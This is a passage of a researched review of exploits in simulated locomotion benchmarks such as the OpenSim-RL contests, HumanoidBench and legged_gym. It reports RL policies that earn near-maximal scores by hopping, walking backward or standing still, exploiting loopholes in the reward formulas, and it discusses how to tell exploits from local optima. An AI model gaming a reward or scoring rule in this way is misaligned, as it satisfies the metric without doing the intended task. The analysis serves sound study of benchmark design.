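# Exploits in newer simulated locomotion benchmarks

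## The newer benchmarks and what counts as an exploit

Simulated locomotion benchmarks are standard tasks in which a learning program controls a simulated body, such as a human skeleton or a four-legged robot, and earns a score for how well the body walks or runs. Researchers use them to compare learning methods and, increasingly, to prepare controllers for real robots or to study how people move. In the early benchmarks, programs often earned high scores without walking or running well. Later benchmarks added muscles, models of real machines and stricter scoring, but some programs still scored well in ways the designers had not intended. A simulated body can move strangely for several reasons, and only some of them involve a flaw in the benchmark, so it takes some care to distinguish these cases from gaits that merely look odd.

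### How a simulated body learns to walk

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each time step, the program receives measurements such as joint angles, speeds and the position of the pelvis. It then applies a rule, called the policy, to choose an action, which is how hard to drive each motor or excite each muscle. A physics engine calculates where the body will be a fraction of a second later by solving the equations of motion for the linked bones or metal parts, adding a force from the ground wherever a foot presses into it. The program receives a number, the reward, and the cycle repeats. One complete attempt, called an episode, ends when time is up or when a termination condition stops it early, usually because the body has fallen. The rewards of one episode add up to the return, which most benchmarks report as the score.

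Caggiano, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MyoSuite*, give the standard formal version, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T$ that produces the next state from the current state and action, a reward function $R$, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards:

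$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Nothing in this formulation refers to walking. The policy can learn what the designers want only through the reward, the physics behind $T$ and the rule that ends an episode.

A contest of 2018 shows how little that can be. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, describe an opening round in which a simulated skeleton had to move forward at 3 metres per second. At each hundredth of a second it earned

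$$9 - |v - 3|^2$$

where $v$ is the velocity of the pelvis. A skeleton that stands still earns nothing, one that moves at 2 metres per second earns 8 points per step, and one that moves at exactly 3 earns 9. The episode lasts ten seconds, so the most anyone can get is 9,000. If the pelvis drops below 0.6 metres the episode stops and the remaining points are lost. The score therefore depends on the speed and the height of the pelvis, and any movement of the legs that produces the right speed is worth the same.

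### Why the early tasks had successors

The best-known early locomotion tasks came with OpenAI Gym, a collection of training environments from 2016, and ran on the MuJoCo physics engine. In *Learning to Run challenge*, Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018) objected that the simulated bodies in these tasks had simple motors at frictionless joints, with none of the delays of real muscle, and that successful policies typically moved unnaturally. They conjectured that reinforcement learning would produce more realistic motion if the bodies and their actuators were closer to biology.

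A year later, Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain*, listed three possible sources of odd behaviour. The physics may be wrong, because simulators offer perfect floors, no wind, and motors that respond instantly and without noise. The task may fail to capture what a real animal or robot has to do. Or the simulated body may lack constraints that a real one has, such as wear, fatigue and mechanical stress. Their examples of the last are a walker that drags a leg, which a real walker would avoid because legs wear out, and one that flails its arms, which uses up a real body's energy. They gave the list as background to an experiment in which they trained a four-legged body faster by adding mirror images of its own experience, and they did not test the list. It is still useful for sorting the upgrades that followed,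 because each of them changes the physics, the task or the constraints.

### Three families of newer benchmarks

The musculoskeletal family puts muscles on the skeleton. OpenSim-RL, the software behind the contests of 2017 and 2018, wraps a biomechanics simulator from Stanford called OpenSim. The skeleton of 2017 had 7 rigid parts, 9 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and 18 muscles, and it could move only in a flat plane. Kidziński and colleagues give the force of each muscle as

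$$F_{muscle} = F_{max}\left(a\, f_{active}(l)\, f_{velocity}(v) + f_{passive}(l)\right)$$

where $F_{max}$ is the muscle's greatest force at constant length, $a$ its activation between 0 and 1, $l$ its length and $v$ the speed at which it shortens or lengthens. Activation lags behind the control signal, so the policy cannot call up full force at once. Springs that stiffen near the end of a joint's range stand in for ligaments. The contest scored distance covered in ten seconds over a course of soft balls whose positions competitors did not know in advance. The 2018 version allowed sideways movement, replaced the right lower leg with a prosthesis, asked for changing speeds and directions, and deducted points for muscle effort.

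OpenSim is slow, which is one reason for MyoSuite, a set of musculoskeletal models that run in MuJoCo. Caggiano and colleagues measured them running 70 to 4,000 times as fast as OpenSim, and attributed most of the gain to a simpler muscle implementation. Their first release had a finger, an elbow and a hand, but no legs. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that legs with 80 muscles entered the yearly MyoSuite contest in 2023, for a game of chase-tag, and that by 2025 a penalty-kick task used a model with legs and a trunk, 290 muscles and no arms. The paper also notes that tendons in MuJoCo are infinitely stiff. The OpenSim model of 2017 had far fewer muscles, but its tendons stretched, which is more realistic because tendons in a living leg store and return energy at each step.

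HumanoidBench belongs to a second family, which takes its bodies from robots that exist. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, simulate the Unitree H1, a full-size commercial humanoid, with a dexterous hand on each arm. It has 61 actuators and 27 tasks, of which 12 are locomotion. They criticised earlier work for simplistic humanoids with inaccurate physics and collisions, and divided the surfaces of their own model into many small pieces so that contact would register more precisely. The reward for the walking task is a product:

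$$R = height \times upright \times e \times tol(v_x, (1, \infty), 1)$$

The first two factors reward a high head and a vertical torso. The factor $e$ rewards small control effort but never drops below 0.8, so high effort reduces the reward by at most a fifth. The function *tol* equals 1 when its first argument, here the forward speed, is inside the given range, and shrinks outside it. Because the factors are multiplied together, a robot that slides on its stomach at full speed gets little reward.

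The third family runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which can simulate thousands of robots at once. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues used *Isaac Gym*, a simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, to train a humanoid to run. Training took under four minutes, with 4,096 copies simulated at once on one GPU. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used the same simulator to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in the legged_gym code base. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, and MuJoCo Playground, which runs on the GPU version of MuJoCo, also belong to this family.

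The legged_gym robot must follow a commanded velocity over flat, sloped, rough and stepped ground. Its reward has nine weighted terms. The main ones reward matching the command, and others penalize joint torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of joint target, and collisions of the knees and shanks. Another term rewards longer steps, because Rudin and colleagues found that the resulting motion looked better. During training they gave each robot a random floor friction between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the measurements, and pushed every robot every ten seconds. A small neural network modelled ANYmal's real motors. They then ran the policies on the physical robot, which is a stricter test than any scoring rule.

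The table below pairs these upgrades with the weaknesses they could be expected to fix. The designers seldom named a weakness, so most of the pairings are inferences from the designs.

| Family | Realism upgrade | Weakness it could close | Source of odd behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musculoskeletal (OpenSim-RL) | Muscles with limited and delayed force | Instant, jerky torques that no animal can produce | Physics |
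| Musculoskeletal (OpenSim-RL) | Ligament springs, with a penalty for straining them; later an effort penalty | Joints bent to their limits; wasteful movement | Missing constraints |
| Musculoskeletal (OpenSim-RL) | Unknown obstacles; changing speed commands | A gait that works on one flat track at one speed | Task |
| Musculoskeletal (MyoSuite) | Muscle models in a fast engine with full contact | Unphysical contact with objects; coarse simulation for the sake of speed | Physics |
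| Humanoid (HumanoidBench) | Body and collision surfaces of a robot on sale | Gaits that depend on a body nobody could build | Physics |
| Humanoid (HumanoidBench) | Head height, upright torso and effort as factors in the reward | Crawling, rolling or flailing forward | Task and constraints |
| GPU-parallel (Isaac Gym, legged_gym) | Random friction, sensor noise and pushes | Reliance on one exact floor and perfect measurements | Physics |
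| GPU-parallel (legged_gym) | Motor model learned from the real robot | Reliance on perfect motors | Physics |
| GPU-parallel (legged_gym) | Velocity commands over varied terrain | Lunging forward at whatever speed pays best | Task |
| GPU-parallel (legged_gym) | Deductions for torque, acceleration and limb collisions | Vibrating joints; walking on the knees | Missing constraints |

To train with 32,768 robots in parallel, Sferrazza and colleagues had to remove their humanoid's hands and let only its feet collide with the ground, because computing every possible contact removed most of the speedup from parallel simulation. They trained only one component this way, a policy for reaching, and it transferred to the full model. Still, parallel simulation speeds up training but also gives researchers a reason to leave contacts out.

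### Defining an exploit

An exploit is behaviour that scores about as well as the behaviour the designers wanted, or better, through a feature of the simulator or scoring rule that they did not mean to reward. The score must depend on that feature, so the same policy would earn much less if only that feature were corrected. Evidence of what the designers meant to reward has to come from the task description, the accompanying paper or a later patch.

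Let $B$ be the benchmark, $B'$ the same benchmark with only the suspect feature corrected, and $J_B(\pi)$ the return of policy $\pi$ on $B$. An exploit shows up as a high $J_B(\pi)$ and a much lower $J_{B'}(\pi)$. This test works well for a scoring rule, since anyone with a recording of the motion can apply the corrected rule to it. It is much less reliable for physics, because learned policies often break under small changes of any kind. A policy that falls over in the corrected simulator may simply be brittle, without having exploited the error. A fairer test changes some unrelated parameter by a similar amount for comparison, or retrains from scratch in the corrected simulator and checks whether the behaviour comes back.

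Poor local optima are easy to confuse with exploits. A local optimum is a behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different behaviour would score far better. In the hurdle task of HumanoidBench, Sferrazza and colleagues saw the robot run at the barrier, brace itself and collide in a pose that kept it on its feet. A collision cuts the reward to a tenth, but the robot keeps colliding because it never discovers jumping. On the high bar, the same robot clung on to keep the episode going and did not learn to swing. Both behaviours resemble exploits because they avoid triggering the termination rule, but neither earns a high score.

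Whether an odd gait counts as an exploit is a matter of degree. The team that won in 2018 reported that its early skeletons walked sideways like crabs or dragged a leg, and called these gaits local optima. At a steady speed, such gaits earned nearly equal rewards. A gait like this starts to count as an exploit when it also scores as well as proper walking.

A flaw that no policy uses is a bug and nothing more. Stelmaszczyk, who entered the 2017 contest with a partner and came 22nd, describes a memory leak in the simulator that could swallow 30 gigabytes in a day. It was a nuisance and had no bearing on anyone's score. A more tempting flaw sat in the scoring rule of the same contest, which was

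$$\text{distance} - \lambda \int_0^T \sqrt{L(t)}\, dt$$

with $L$ the sum of the squared ligament forces. The organisers meant the second term to discourage movements that would injure a joint. By mistake they set $\lambda$ to $10^{-7}$, much lower than they had planned. At that value a combined ligament force of 10,000 newtons, held for the entire ten seconds, costs one centimetre, and the best runners covered about 46 metres. The penalty was close to absent. Whether any runner profited from its absence is a separate question, and answering it would take a rescoring of the runs with the penalty at its intended strength.

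Some gaits work but look silly. Stelmaszczyk calls his skeleton's gait "cheerful", and a reader compared it to Monty Python's Ministry of Silly Walks. The contest rewarded distance, which the skeleton covered. Unless its speed came from a fault in the simulator, its silly appearance is not evidence of an exploit.

Most of these merely odd gaits probably come from missing constraints, the last item on Mishra and colleagues' list. A designer who never modelled wear has little reason to call it an exploit when a body drags its leg. The term fits better when the designer tried to include the constraint but got it wrong, as with the ligament penalty, because the behaviour then defeats a stated aim.

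### Two hard cases

Suppose a designer asks for fast walking and the policy produces a gait in which both feet leave the ground at once, which in a person would be running. Whether this is an exploit depends on what "walk" meant in the task. In the four-legged tasks that Mishra and colleagues used, from a DeepMind suite, "walk" and "run" differ only in the desired speed. A body that reaches the walking speed with a bouncing gait has therefore done what was asked. The gait might disappoint someone who expected walking, but it is an odd gait rather than an exploit.

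HumanoidBench is a harder example. The stated objective of its walking task is to keep forward velocity close to 1 metre per second, but the robot earns the full speed reward at any speed at or above that. A robot running at 3 metres per second would earn that full reward while missing the objective, and it would lose most of its score under a corrected rule with an upper speed limit. By the definition, this is an exploit because of the robot's speed, whether or not its feet leave the ground.

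The objective sets no upper limit on speed, so it allows running, but running earns no more reward than walking at the right speed. A policy would need some other reason to run, such as running being easier to learn. The designers may also not have cared about speeds above the target and worded the objective loosely. Unless a policy has been observed running, this is only a loophole in the formula and doesn't count as an exploit.

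The second case is Dick Fosbury, who won the 1968 Olympic high jump by going over the bar backwards. The rules required jumpers to take off from one foot and leave the bar standing, and whoever wrote them had surely not pictured his technique. It was still not an exploit, because the purpose of the high jump is to find out who can jump highest, and his win reflected that. The definition of an exploit should therefore depend on whether the designers meant to reward the behaviour, not on whether they foresaw it.

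What counts as an exploit matters for the muscle benchmarks because their designers hoped for surprising results. Kidziński and colleagues suggested that their models could be used to fine-tune high-jump technique, and that reinforcement learning might find more efficient ways of moving than people's own. By that standard, a simulated runner's new and better stride would be a success, unless its speed came from knees bending further than real ligaments would tolerate, in which case it would be an exploit. A viewer could not distinguish the two from the video alone.

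Sports have restricted some other new techniques. In the 1980s, some backstroke swimmers covered much of a lap underwater, which was legal and fast, until the sport's international federation capped the distance. A later patch like that is good evidence of what the designers want now, but weaker evidence of what they wanted at the time, since they may have changed their minds after seeing the result.

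### Where the reports come from

In writing on AI safety, "reward hacking" usually means roughly what "exploit" means above, but Stelmaszczyk uses it for something his own team did on purpose. Their training runs kept getting stuck on skeletons that jumped in place, so they added a small reward for each time step without a fall. They also rewarded speed instead of distance, rewarded keeping the head in front of the pelvis, and penalised straight legs. The organisers themselves call this reward shaping, and it isn't cheating, because the contest still scored the finished skeleton on distance alone. Anyone who collects cases by searching contest write-ups for "reward hacking" will therefore also find ordinary engineering of this kind.

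Most of what is known about the contests comes from the competitors, and the organisers chose which competitors would write. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) collects eight solutions by invited top teams, out of 442 teams that entered. The volume on the 2018 contest has thirteen, out of 425 teams. Chapters by winning teams mainly describe what worked and give failures a sentence or two. The winners' remark about crab-like walking is typical, giving neither the scores of the odd gaits nor the number of runs that ended in one. Lower-ranked teams can be franker in blog posts, and Stelmaszczyk's has animations of skeletons that went wrong, but few teams wrote one.

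Organisers sometimes check the motion themselves, but their checks have limits. After the 2017 contest, Kidziński and colleagues reran the submitted controllers and compared their joint angles with those of 20 human runners. This is better evidence than anyone's description of the motion. However, they ran the controllers on flat ground without obstacles, looked only at the last five seconds of each run, and averaged each controller's strides into one. The analysis would have missed any trick that was used at the start of the race or involved the obstacles.

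Benchmark papers mostly print learning curves, which show the return going up over training but not how the body moved. The HumanoidBench curves average three training runs per method. Either a good walk or an exploit can produce a high curve, and the reader needs a video or the trained policy to tell them apart.

Public code fills in some of this because it contains the exact reward and termination rules, often with comments explaining why a line exists. A comment such as "stops the robot from doing X" is good evidence that a developer believed X was a problem. But it seldom comes with a recording or a measurement, and the developer may have added the line as a precaution.

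The strength of the evidence varies from case to case. The strongest comes from rerunning a policy with the suspect feature corrected, or at least in a second physics engine. An observed behaviour that matches a loophole visible in the reward formula is still fairly strong evidence. A competitor's description or a short animation shows that something odd happened but doesn't establish the cause. The weakest evidence is a loophole inferred from the formula alone, like the fast runner in HumanoidBench's walking task. None of these reports can show how common exploits are, because thousands of people have trained policies on these benchmarks, most of them published nothing, and a policy that exploited a loophole without looking odd would probably have been recorded as a success.

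## Walking and running competitions with simulated muscles

The OpenSim-RL contests ran from 2017 to 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Each year the organisers changed the skeleton, the task and the score. They published the formulas, and most of the leading teams described how their skeletons moved, so readers can work out how much the score depended on the gait. All three formulas measure the motion of the pelvis, and the later two also penalise muscle effort. None has a term for which way the body faces or for whether both legs share the work.

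### 2017: distance in ten seconds

The 2017 competition used a two-dimensional skeleton with 18 muscles. The score was the distance the skeleton's pelvis travelled in ten seconds, minus the ligament penalty. A run ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres. In some runs, the skeleton also had a weakened psoas muscle, which swings the leg forward.

The organisers, Kidziński and colleagues, thought competitors might cheat by making the skeleton replay real or engineered motion data, and they hid the layout of the final course partly to make replays fail. They had added the ligament penalty to promote realistic movement, but with its mistaken weight it could hardly do so.

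Sharada Mohanty, one of the organisers, wrote in Computer Vision News (2018) that many policies at the top of the early leaderboard ended up hopping, or moved in ways that people do not. In the teams' accounts, which Kidziński and colleagues collected, one team describes a skeleton that jumped like a kangaroo and another skeleton that never bent one of its legs. In a different team's runs, one leg passively followed the other. Some teams responded by rewarding bent knees or penalising straight legs during training.

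Mohanty attributes this to training getting stuck. The early leaders mostly used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which changes the policy only a little at each update. Once a skeleton has learned to hop, small updates improve the hop but never lead to running, because its first attempts at running would score worse. Mohanty adds that these policies stopped improving once they reached a certain return. Later in the contest, teams moved to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which needs fewer simulated steps because it reuses old experience. The best skeletons reached about 4.5 metres per second.

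The skeletons of 2017 therefore hopped mostly because the search failed to find a faster gait. Distance has no upper limit, and a skeleton hopping at full speed still falls behind one that runs, so its team has a reason to abandon the hop. The sample solution on the leaderboard covered about 20 metres and the best entry nearly 46.

The fast simulated runners still did not move quite like people. Kidziński and colleagues compared the controllers ranked from 1st to 47th with human runners. The simulated joints straightened during the first 40% of the stride and then bent to lift the leg, much as a person's do. But the hips swung too far in both directions, and the knee was too bent when the foot landed. The knee also reached its greatest bend about 80% of the way through the stride, compared with about 65% in people.

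The organisers thought the flat skeleton might explain the hip motion. A real runner can swing a leg slightly outward to clear the ground, but the simulated one could not, so it had to lift its leg higher. The organisers suggested letting the hips move sideways and adding a reward term for energy. The next contest allowed sideways hip movement and penalised muscle effort.

### 2018: following a commanded speed

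The skeleton of 2018, with its prosthetic right shin and foot, had 14 degrees of freedom and 19 muscles, including a pair at each hip that pull the leg outward and inward. In the final round the velocity command started at 1.25 metres per second straight ahead. It changed about three times in a run, each time by up to half a metre per second in speed and up to 22.5 degrees in direction. Kidziński and colleagues give the score as

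$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( 10 - |v_{t,x} - w_{t,x}|^2 - |v_{t,z} - w_{t,z}|^2 - 0.001 \sum_{i=1}^{19} a_{t,i}^2 \right)$$

where $v_x$ and $v_z$ are the forward and sideways velocities of the pelvis, $w_x$ and $w_z$ the commanded values, and $a_i$ the activation of muscle $i$. A full run has 1,000 steps, so the most anyone can score is 10,000. As before, a fall ends the run and forfeits the remaining points. The official result was the average of ten runs. The organisers added the effort term because they wanted the movement to stay as natural as possible.

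Consider a skeleton that stands still while the command stays at 1.25 metres per second. At each step it earns

$$10 - 1.25^2 = 8.4375$$

which comes to about 8,440 points in a full run, or 84% of the maximum, without taking a step. In the opening round, where the target was 3 metres per second, the same skeleton would have earned nothing. Changing commands make standing still slightly less profitable. The team that came tenth generated thousands of commands and found that the forward component averaged 1.27 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the sideways component averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.36. On those figures a motionless skeleton earns about 8.2 points a step.

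The effort term is tiny compared with the rest of the reward. With all 19 muscles fully active, the penalty is $0.001 \times 19 = 0.019$ points a step, or 19 points in a run worth 10,000. Moving 0.14 metres per second faster or slower than the commanded speed loses about as many points. No gait fully activates every muscle, so the effort term could separate the scores of two gaits by only a few points.

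Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth, found that his skeletons ended up standing still in training. In his training reward, he multiplied the speed penalty by eight and capped it at 12, which turned the 8.44 points for standing still into a loss of 2. Aditya Bhatt, who came eighth, switched to a training reward of 10 divided by one plus the squared speed error, which gives only 3.9 points for standing still at the opening command. Lance Rane, who came seventh, removed one part of his training method as an experiment and got skeletons that scored relatively well by mostly staying in place. But standing still could not win the contest, because every team in the top ten scored above 9,800.

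Those ten scores ran from 9,809 to 9,981, a range of less than 2% of the scale. Some of the difference arose in the first second. The skeleton starts from rest, and if it picks up speed evenly over half a second it loses about 26 points, more than the effort term can subtract in a whole run. The third, eighth and tenth teams all said that many of their lost points came from the start. The ranking therefore largely reflected how quickly a skeleton got going and how closely its pelvis followed the command, and a skeleton could do both well with a very odd gait.

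### The backward walker and the hopper

The second-place team, from the AI company NNAISENSE in Lugano, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a relative of TRPO that also improves the policy in small steps. The team knew that a policy trained this way seldom changes its gait once it has one, so they started 50 training runs in parallel, picked two policies that scored well and moved differently from each other, and trained those two further. The process took about two weeks and 130,000 processor-hours.

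The policy called the Dancer sets off forward on its prosthetic leg, turns around within a few steps and walks backward for the rest of the run. The Jumper lifts its prosthetic leg at the start and hops on the healthy one throughout, using the prosthesis for balance. The team published the average scores and the points each policy lost to each term of the formula.

| Policy | Average score | Standard deviation | Lost to forward speed error | Lost to sideways speed error | Lost to muscle effort |
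|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer (walks backward) | 9954.5 | 6.7 | 30.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Jumper (hops on the healthy leg) | 9949.0 | 15.1 | 32.3 | 12.9 | 5.8 |

Hopping on one leg and walking backward scored 5.5 points apart on a scale of 10,000, which is less than the hopper's variation between runs. Nearly all of the difference comes from sideways speed. The backward walker lost 6.9 points, or 0.07% of its score, to muscle effort. It would lose the same amount by keeping about seven of its 19 muscles fully active for the entire run. The hopper lost less, so the effort term, which the organisers had added to encourage natural movement, slightly favoured hopping on one leg.

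Hopping is the easier of the two to classify. The organisers ran the contest to learn how people and prostheses work together, so that engineers could design better prostheses. They could learn little about this from a skeleton that pushes only with its healthy leg and holds the prosthesis out for balance. They cannot have meant to reward hopping, yet it came within a few points of the best scores, so it fits the definition of an exploit.

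Backward walking is a less clear case of an exploit. The skeleton uses both legs, and the team thought walking backward had emerged in training because it coped better with changes of command. The task description specified only a speed and a direction. However, the organisers said they wanted natural movement, and people rarely choose to walk backward.

A correction is easy to write down, because another team wrote one for its own training. The fifth-placed team, from Alibaba, remarked that the simulator favours the target velocity "regardless if the gait is unnatural". They had seen their skeleton walk sideways, and they penalised it by

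$$1 - \cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the direction in which the pelvis faces and the commanded direction. (They wrote it with the separate velocity components, which comes to the same thing.) The penalty is 0 for a skeleton that faces forward, 1 for one that walks like a crab and 2 for one that walks backward. If the official score had included it at full weight, the Dancer would have lost nearly 2 points a step and finished with about 8,000. A skeleton that stood still and faced forward would have beaten it. This is a calculation from the formula and the team's description, not a rescored run, and a retrained policy would presumably have turned round. It does show that the Dancer's score depended on the missing term. The same penalty would not affect a hopper that faces the right way, so the Jumper would need a different correction.

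The NNAISENSE team thought the odd gaits probably came from an unnatural reward, since nobody rewards people for keeping a constant speed. Rane's entry gives this some support. He trained his simulated skeleton partly to imitate recordings of people walking, then removed the imitation reward and trained on the speed goal alone, and the score rose slightly. He suggested this might be because the human pelvis speeds up and slows down within each stride, while the goal assumed a constant speed. If the pelvis's speed varies smoothly between 0.15 metres per second above and below the target, the skeleton loses about 11 points in a run, which is more than either NNAISENSE gait lost for using its muscles.

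Rane's skeleton walked naturally and finished about 100 points behind NNAISENSE's hopper. Rane used roughly 100 processor-hours and NNAISENSE used 130,000, so the difference in score is weak evidence of which gait is better. Someone who saw only the leaderboard could not have told which entry walked like a person.

### Slowing down from a run

The winning team, from the Chinese internet company Baidu, scored 9,981 with a gait that looked human. Its first skeletons, trained from scratch at low speed, walked like crabs or dragged a leg, and the team found their rewards "nearly indistinguishable". With these gaits, the skeletons tended to fall when the commanded speed changed.

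A skeleton that falls halfway through a run loses about 5,000 points, which lowers its ten-run average by 500. In one run of the final evaluation, the ninth-placed team's skeleton never got past about 800 steps. When the team limited how far the command given to the policy could differ from the skeleton's current speed, the score for that run rose by nearly 1,500 points. Bhatt's skeleton averaged 9,912 in his own tests, excluding rare runs with very difficult commands, but it stumbled in one of the ten official runs and finished with 9,852.

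The Alibaba team explained that walking sideways is risky because the skeleton does not turn its body to follow a new direction. The gap between where it faces and where it should go can grow with each change of command, until it is too wide for the gait. Changing commands therefore tested the gait indirectly, although the formula contains no term for gait. The test was incomplete, since the backward walker and the hopper both passed.

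The Baidu team got rid of the odd gaits with curriculum learning, which means training on a series of tasks that lead up to the hard one. They first trained a skeleton to run as fast as it could, and it passed 4 metres per second with a gait that looked reasonably human. When they switched it straight to 1.25 metres per second, it fell much less often than the skeletons trained from scratch, but it was still prone to falling and moved unnaturally. So they lowered the target speed in five equal stages, starting each stage from the previous one's policy. The resulting skeleton walked naturally at 1.25 metres per second and seldom fell.

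That skeleton had learned to move at only one speed. The team next recorded it walking, replaced the commands in the recordings with random ones, and trained the policy to walk at 1.25 metres per second whatever the command. This gave the policy a stable starting point for every command before the team trained it on the contest's changing commands.

A similar approach worked less well for Intel's team, which finished 16th. They began the final round with the policy they had trained to move at 3 metres per second in the opening round, a lunging gait with bent knees. It learned quickly at first, but its score stalled at 9,783. At slow speeds it overshot the target and its waist jerked. The team called starting from this policy perhaps their biggest error. Their result and the Baidu team's failed switch suggest that how the skeleton learns to slow down matters as well as learning to run fast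 first. The Baidu team wrote that they could not fully explain why learning to run fast first leads to a better gait.

To test the method, the Baidu team compared two sets of three training runs with the same network. One set started from the slowed-down runner and the other from scratch. The first scored higher, was more stable and walked naturally, while the second walked like a crab. This comparison is better evidence that a natural gait was worth more points under changing commands than the final leaderboard is. The Baidu team finished 31 points ahead of NNAISENSE, but the two teams also used different learning algorithms. The Baidu skeleton lost only 19 points in total to all the terms of the formula, while the Dancer lost about 45 in its team's tests. Without a breakdown for the Baidu skeleton, we can't tell whether it saved those points through its gait, a quicker start or closer tracking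 of the command.

### 2019: a score meant to encourage natural walking

The organisers removed the prosthesis for 2019 and made the commands harder. The new skeleton had two whole legs and 22 muscles. A map of target velocities led it to a location, where it had to stop and stand for a few seconds before the map directed it to a second location. Runs lasted 25 seconds. In Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*, the organisers say that they also refined the reward to encourage more natural behaviour. They based it on earlier simulation work that had produced humanlike walking. With its weights filled in, the score is

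$$0.1\,N + \sum_{k} \left( 10\,d_k - 3\,c_k - e_k \right) + 500\,G$$

Here $N$ is the number of time steps, out of 2,500, in which the skeleton has not fallen, so the first term is worth up to 250 points. The sum runs over footsteps. Footstep $k$ lasts $d_k$ seconds and earns 10 points a second, which adds up to 250 points over a full run however many footsteps the skeleton takes. For each footstep, the rule subtracts an effort penalty $e_k$ and three times a velocity penalty $c_k$. The last term adds 500 points for each of the $G$ locations, at most two, that the skeleton reaches and stays within 0.3 metres of for long enough. A perfect run would score 1,500.

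Two of the changes address complaints about the 2018 score. The velocity penalty compares the average velocity over a footstep with the average target velocity, so the pelvis can speed up and slow down within the step, as a person's does. Rane would no longer have lost points for imitating this variation in human walking.

The effort penalty is also much larger than in 2018. It is the sum of the squared muscle activations, the same measure of effort as in 2018, added up over time in seconds. If all 22 muscles are fully active for 25 seconds, the penalty is $22 \times 25 = 550$ points, or 37% of the maximum score. The 2018 penalty could take away at most 0.19%. A skeleton that used its muscles as hard as the Dancer did would have lost about 170 points under the 2019 rule.

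Standing still also became a poor strategy. Under the formula, a skeleton that never takes a step earns only the 250 points for staying upright, which is 17% of the maximum, down from 84%.

Only the top three of 323 teams completed the whole task, each averaging more than 1,300 points. According to Song and colleagues, the winner's skeleton turned to face its target and then walked forward with a relatively natural gait. It could turn 180 degrees in a single step, although its body could not twist about the vertical axis. The second and third teams' skeletons moved toward the target gradually, often with side steps. During training, both teams had penalized steps in which one leg crossed over the other.

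Like the Baidu team in 2018, the winners first trained their skeleton to run fast and then slowed it down. Song and colleagues suggest this may work because there are only a few ways to move at very high speed, and they all resemble human sprinting. At walking speed there are many, some of them unnatural and ineffective. A skeleton that learned to sprint first would avoid most of the bad gaits and stay close to human movement as it slowed down.

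The winner's gait was still less humanlike than the walking that earlier control models and optimization methods had produced in simulation. Song and colleagues were not surprised, because one policy had to handle starting, turning, walking and stopping, which made it harder to perfect for any one of them.

### Local optima or a flaw in the score?

The organisers attributed the side-stepping to local optima. They write that training methods of this kind improve a policy in small steps and often get stuck in suboptimal movement, even though natural gaits are more efficient and agile. They compare this with toddlers, who use a variety of gaits, some possibly suboptimal, during their first months of walking. The NNAISENSE team suspected the reward function.

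Both explanations can be true, since a policy can be stuck with a gait and also have little to gain from leaving it. The size of the gain determines what would help. If a natural gait scores much higher, better training should eventually find it, but if it scores about the same, better training will mostly refine whatever gait the skeleton started with.

NNAISENSE's training log seems to fit the second possibility. After the initial stage, which used 36,000 processor-hours, the average training score was 9,796. Another 94,000 hours raised it to 9,952. By the end, the skeletons followed commands better, but one still walked backward and the other still hopped. The team was surely right that its algorithm could not switch gaits. But even a perfect natural walk would have added at most 48 points to the Dancer's final training score, because that score was already so close to the theoretical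 maximum.

The scoring formula mostly explains the unnatural gaits in 2018. The Baidu team's comparison suggests that natural walking scored better because it led to fewer falls, but skeletons that stayed upright scored almost the same whatever their gait. The Alibaba team assumed that the best policy would use a natural gait, and shaped its rewards accordingly. This was a sensible way to make training easier, but the scoring formula did not guarantee that the assumption was true.

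The organisers' explanation holds up better for the 2017 contest, because a hopping skeleton covered less distance than it could have. A skeleton needs an effective gait to go as fast as possible, but in the later contests it had to move at 1.25 metres per second, which many gaits can achieve. The organisers had proposed moving to three dimensions to make the simulation more realistic and improve the gait, but the change made the problem worse by allowing the skeleton to walk sideways, which the two-dimensional skeleton of 2017 could not do.

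The 2019 evidence does not show whether the scoring formula or the training methods explain the side-stepping. The formula still ignored which way the body faced, so a skeleton could side-step to both locations and collect the full 1,000 points for reaching them. Side-stepping could lower its score only through extra effort, inaccurate speed or a fall. The penalty for effort was heavy enough that an inefficient gait should have lost a noticeable number of points, which favours the organisers' explanation. But the second and third teams averaged above 1,300, so they lost fewer than 200 points in total, and the review does not report how much of that was for effort. If most of it was, the formula was already discouraging side-stepping and the training methods failed to eliminate it. If their effort penalties were close to the winner's, the new formula had the same weakness as the old one.

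## Contact and collision exploits

In the contests, a skeleton could hop or walk backward for nearly full marks because the score did not depend on gait. A policy can also gain from errors in the simulated physics, and contact is a likely source of them. Simulators approximate the forces between a foot and the ground, or between two parts of the body, because calculating them takes a lot of computation.

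### How an engine computes contact

Take a rigid foot near a rigid floor. Let $g$ be the gap between them and $f_n$ the force with which the floor pushes up. Then

$$g \ge 0, \qquad f_n \ge 0, \qquad g\, f_n = 0$$

Under the Signorini condition, the foot cannot sink into the floor, and the floor can push on the foot only when they touch and can never pull on it. Friction follows Coulomb's law: the sideways force is at most $\mu f_n$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $f_n$ is the normal force. When the foot slides, friction reaches this maximum and points opposite to the motion. The contact forces this law allows form a cone. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on correcting simulated collisions with real data, explains that solving both rules exactly is slow and prone to numerical instability. Most engines therefore relax one of them.

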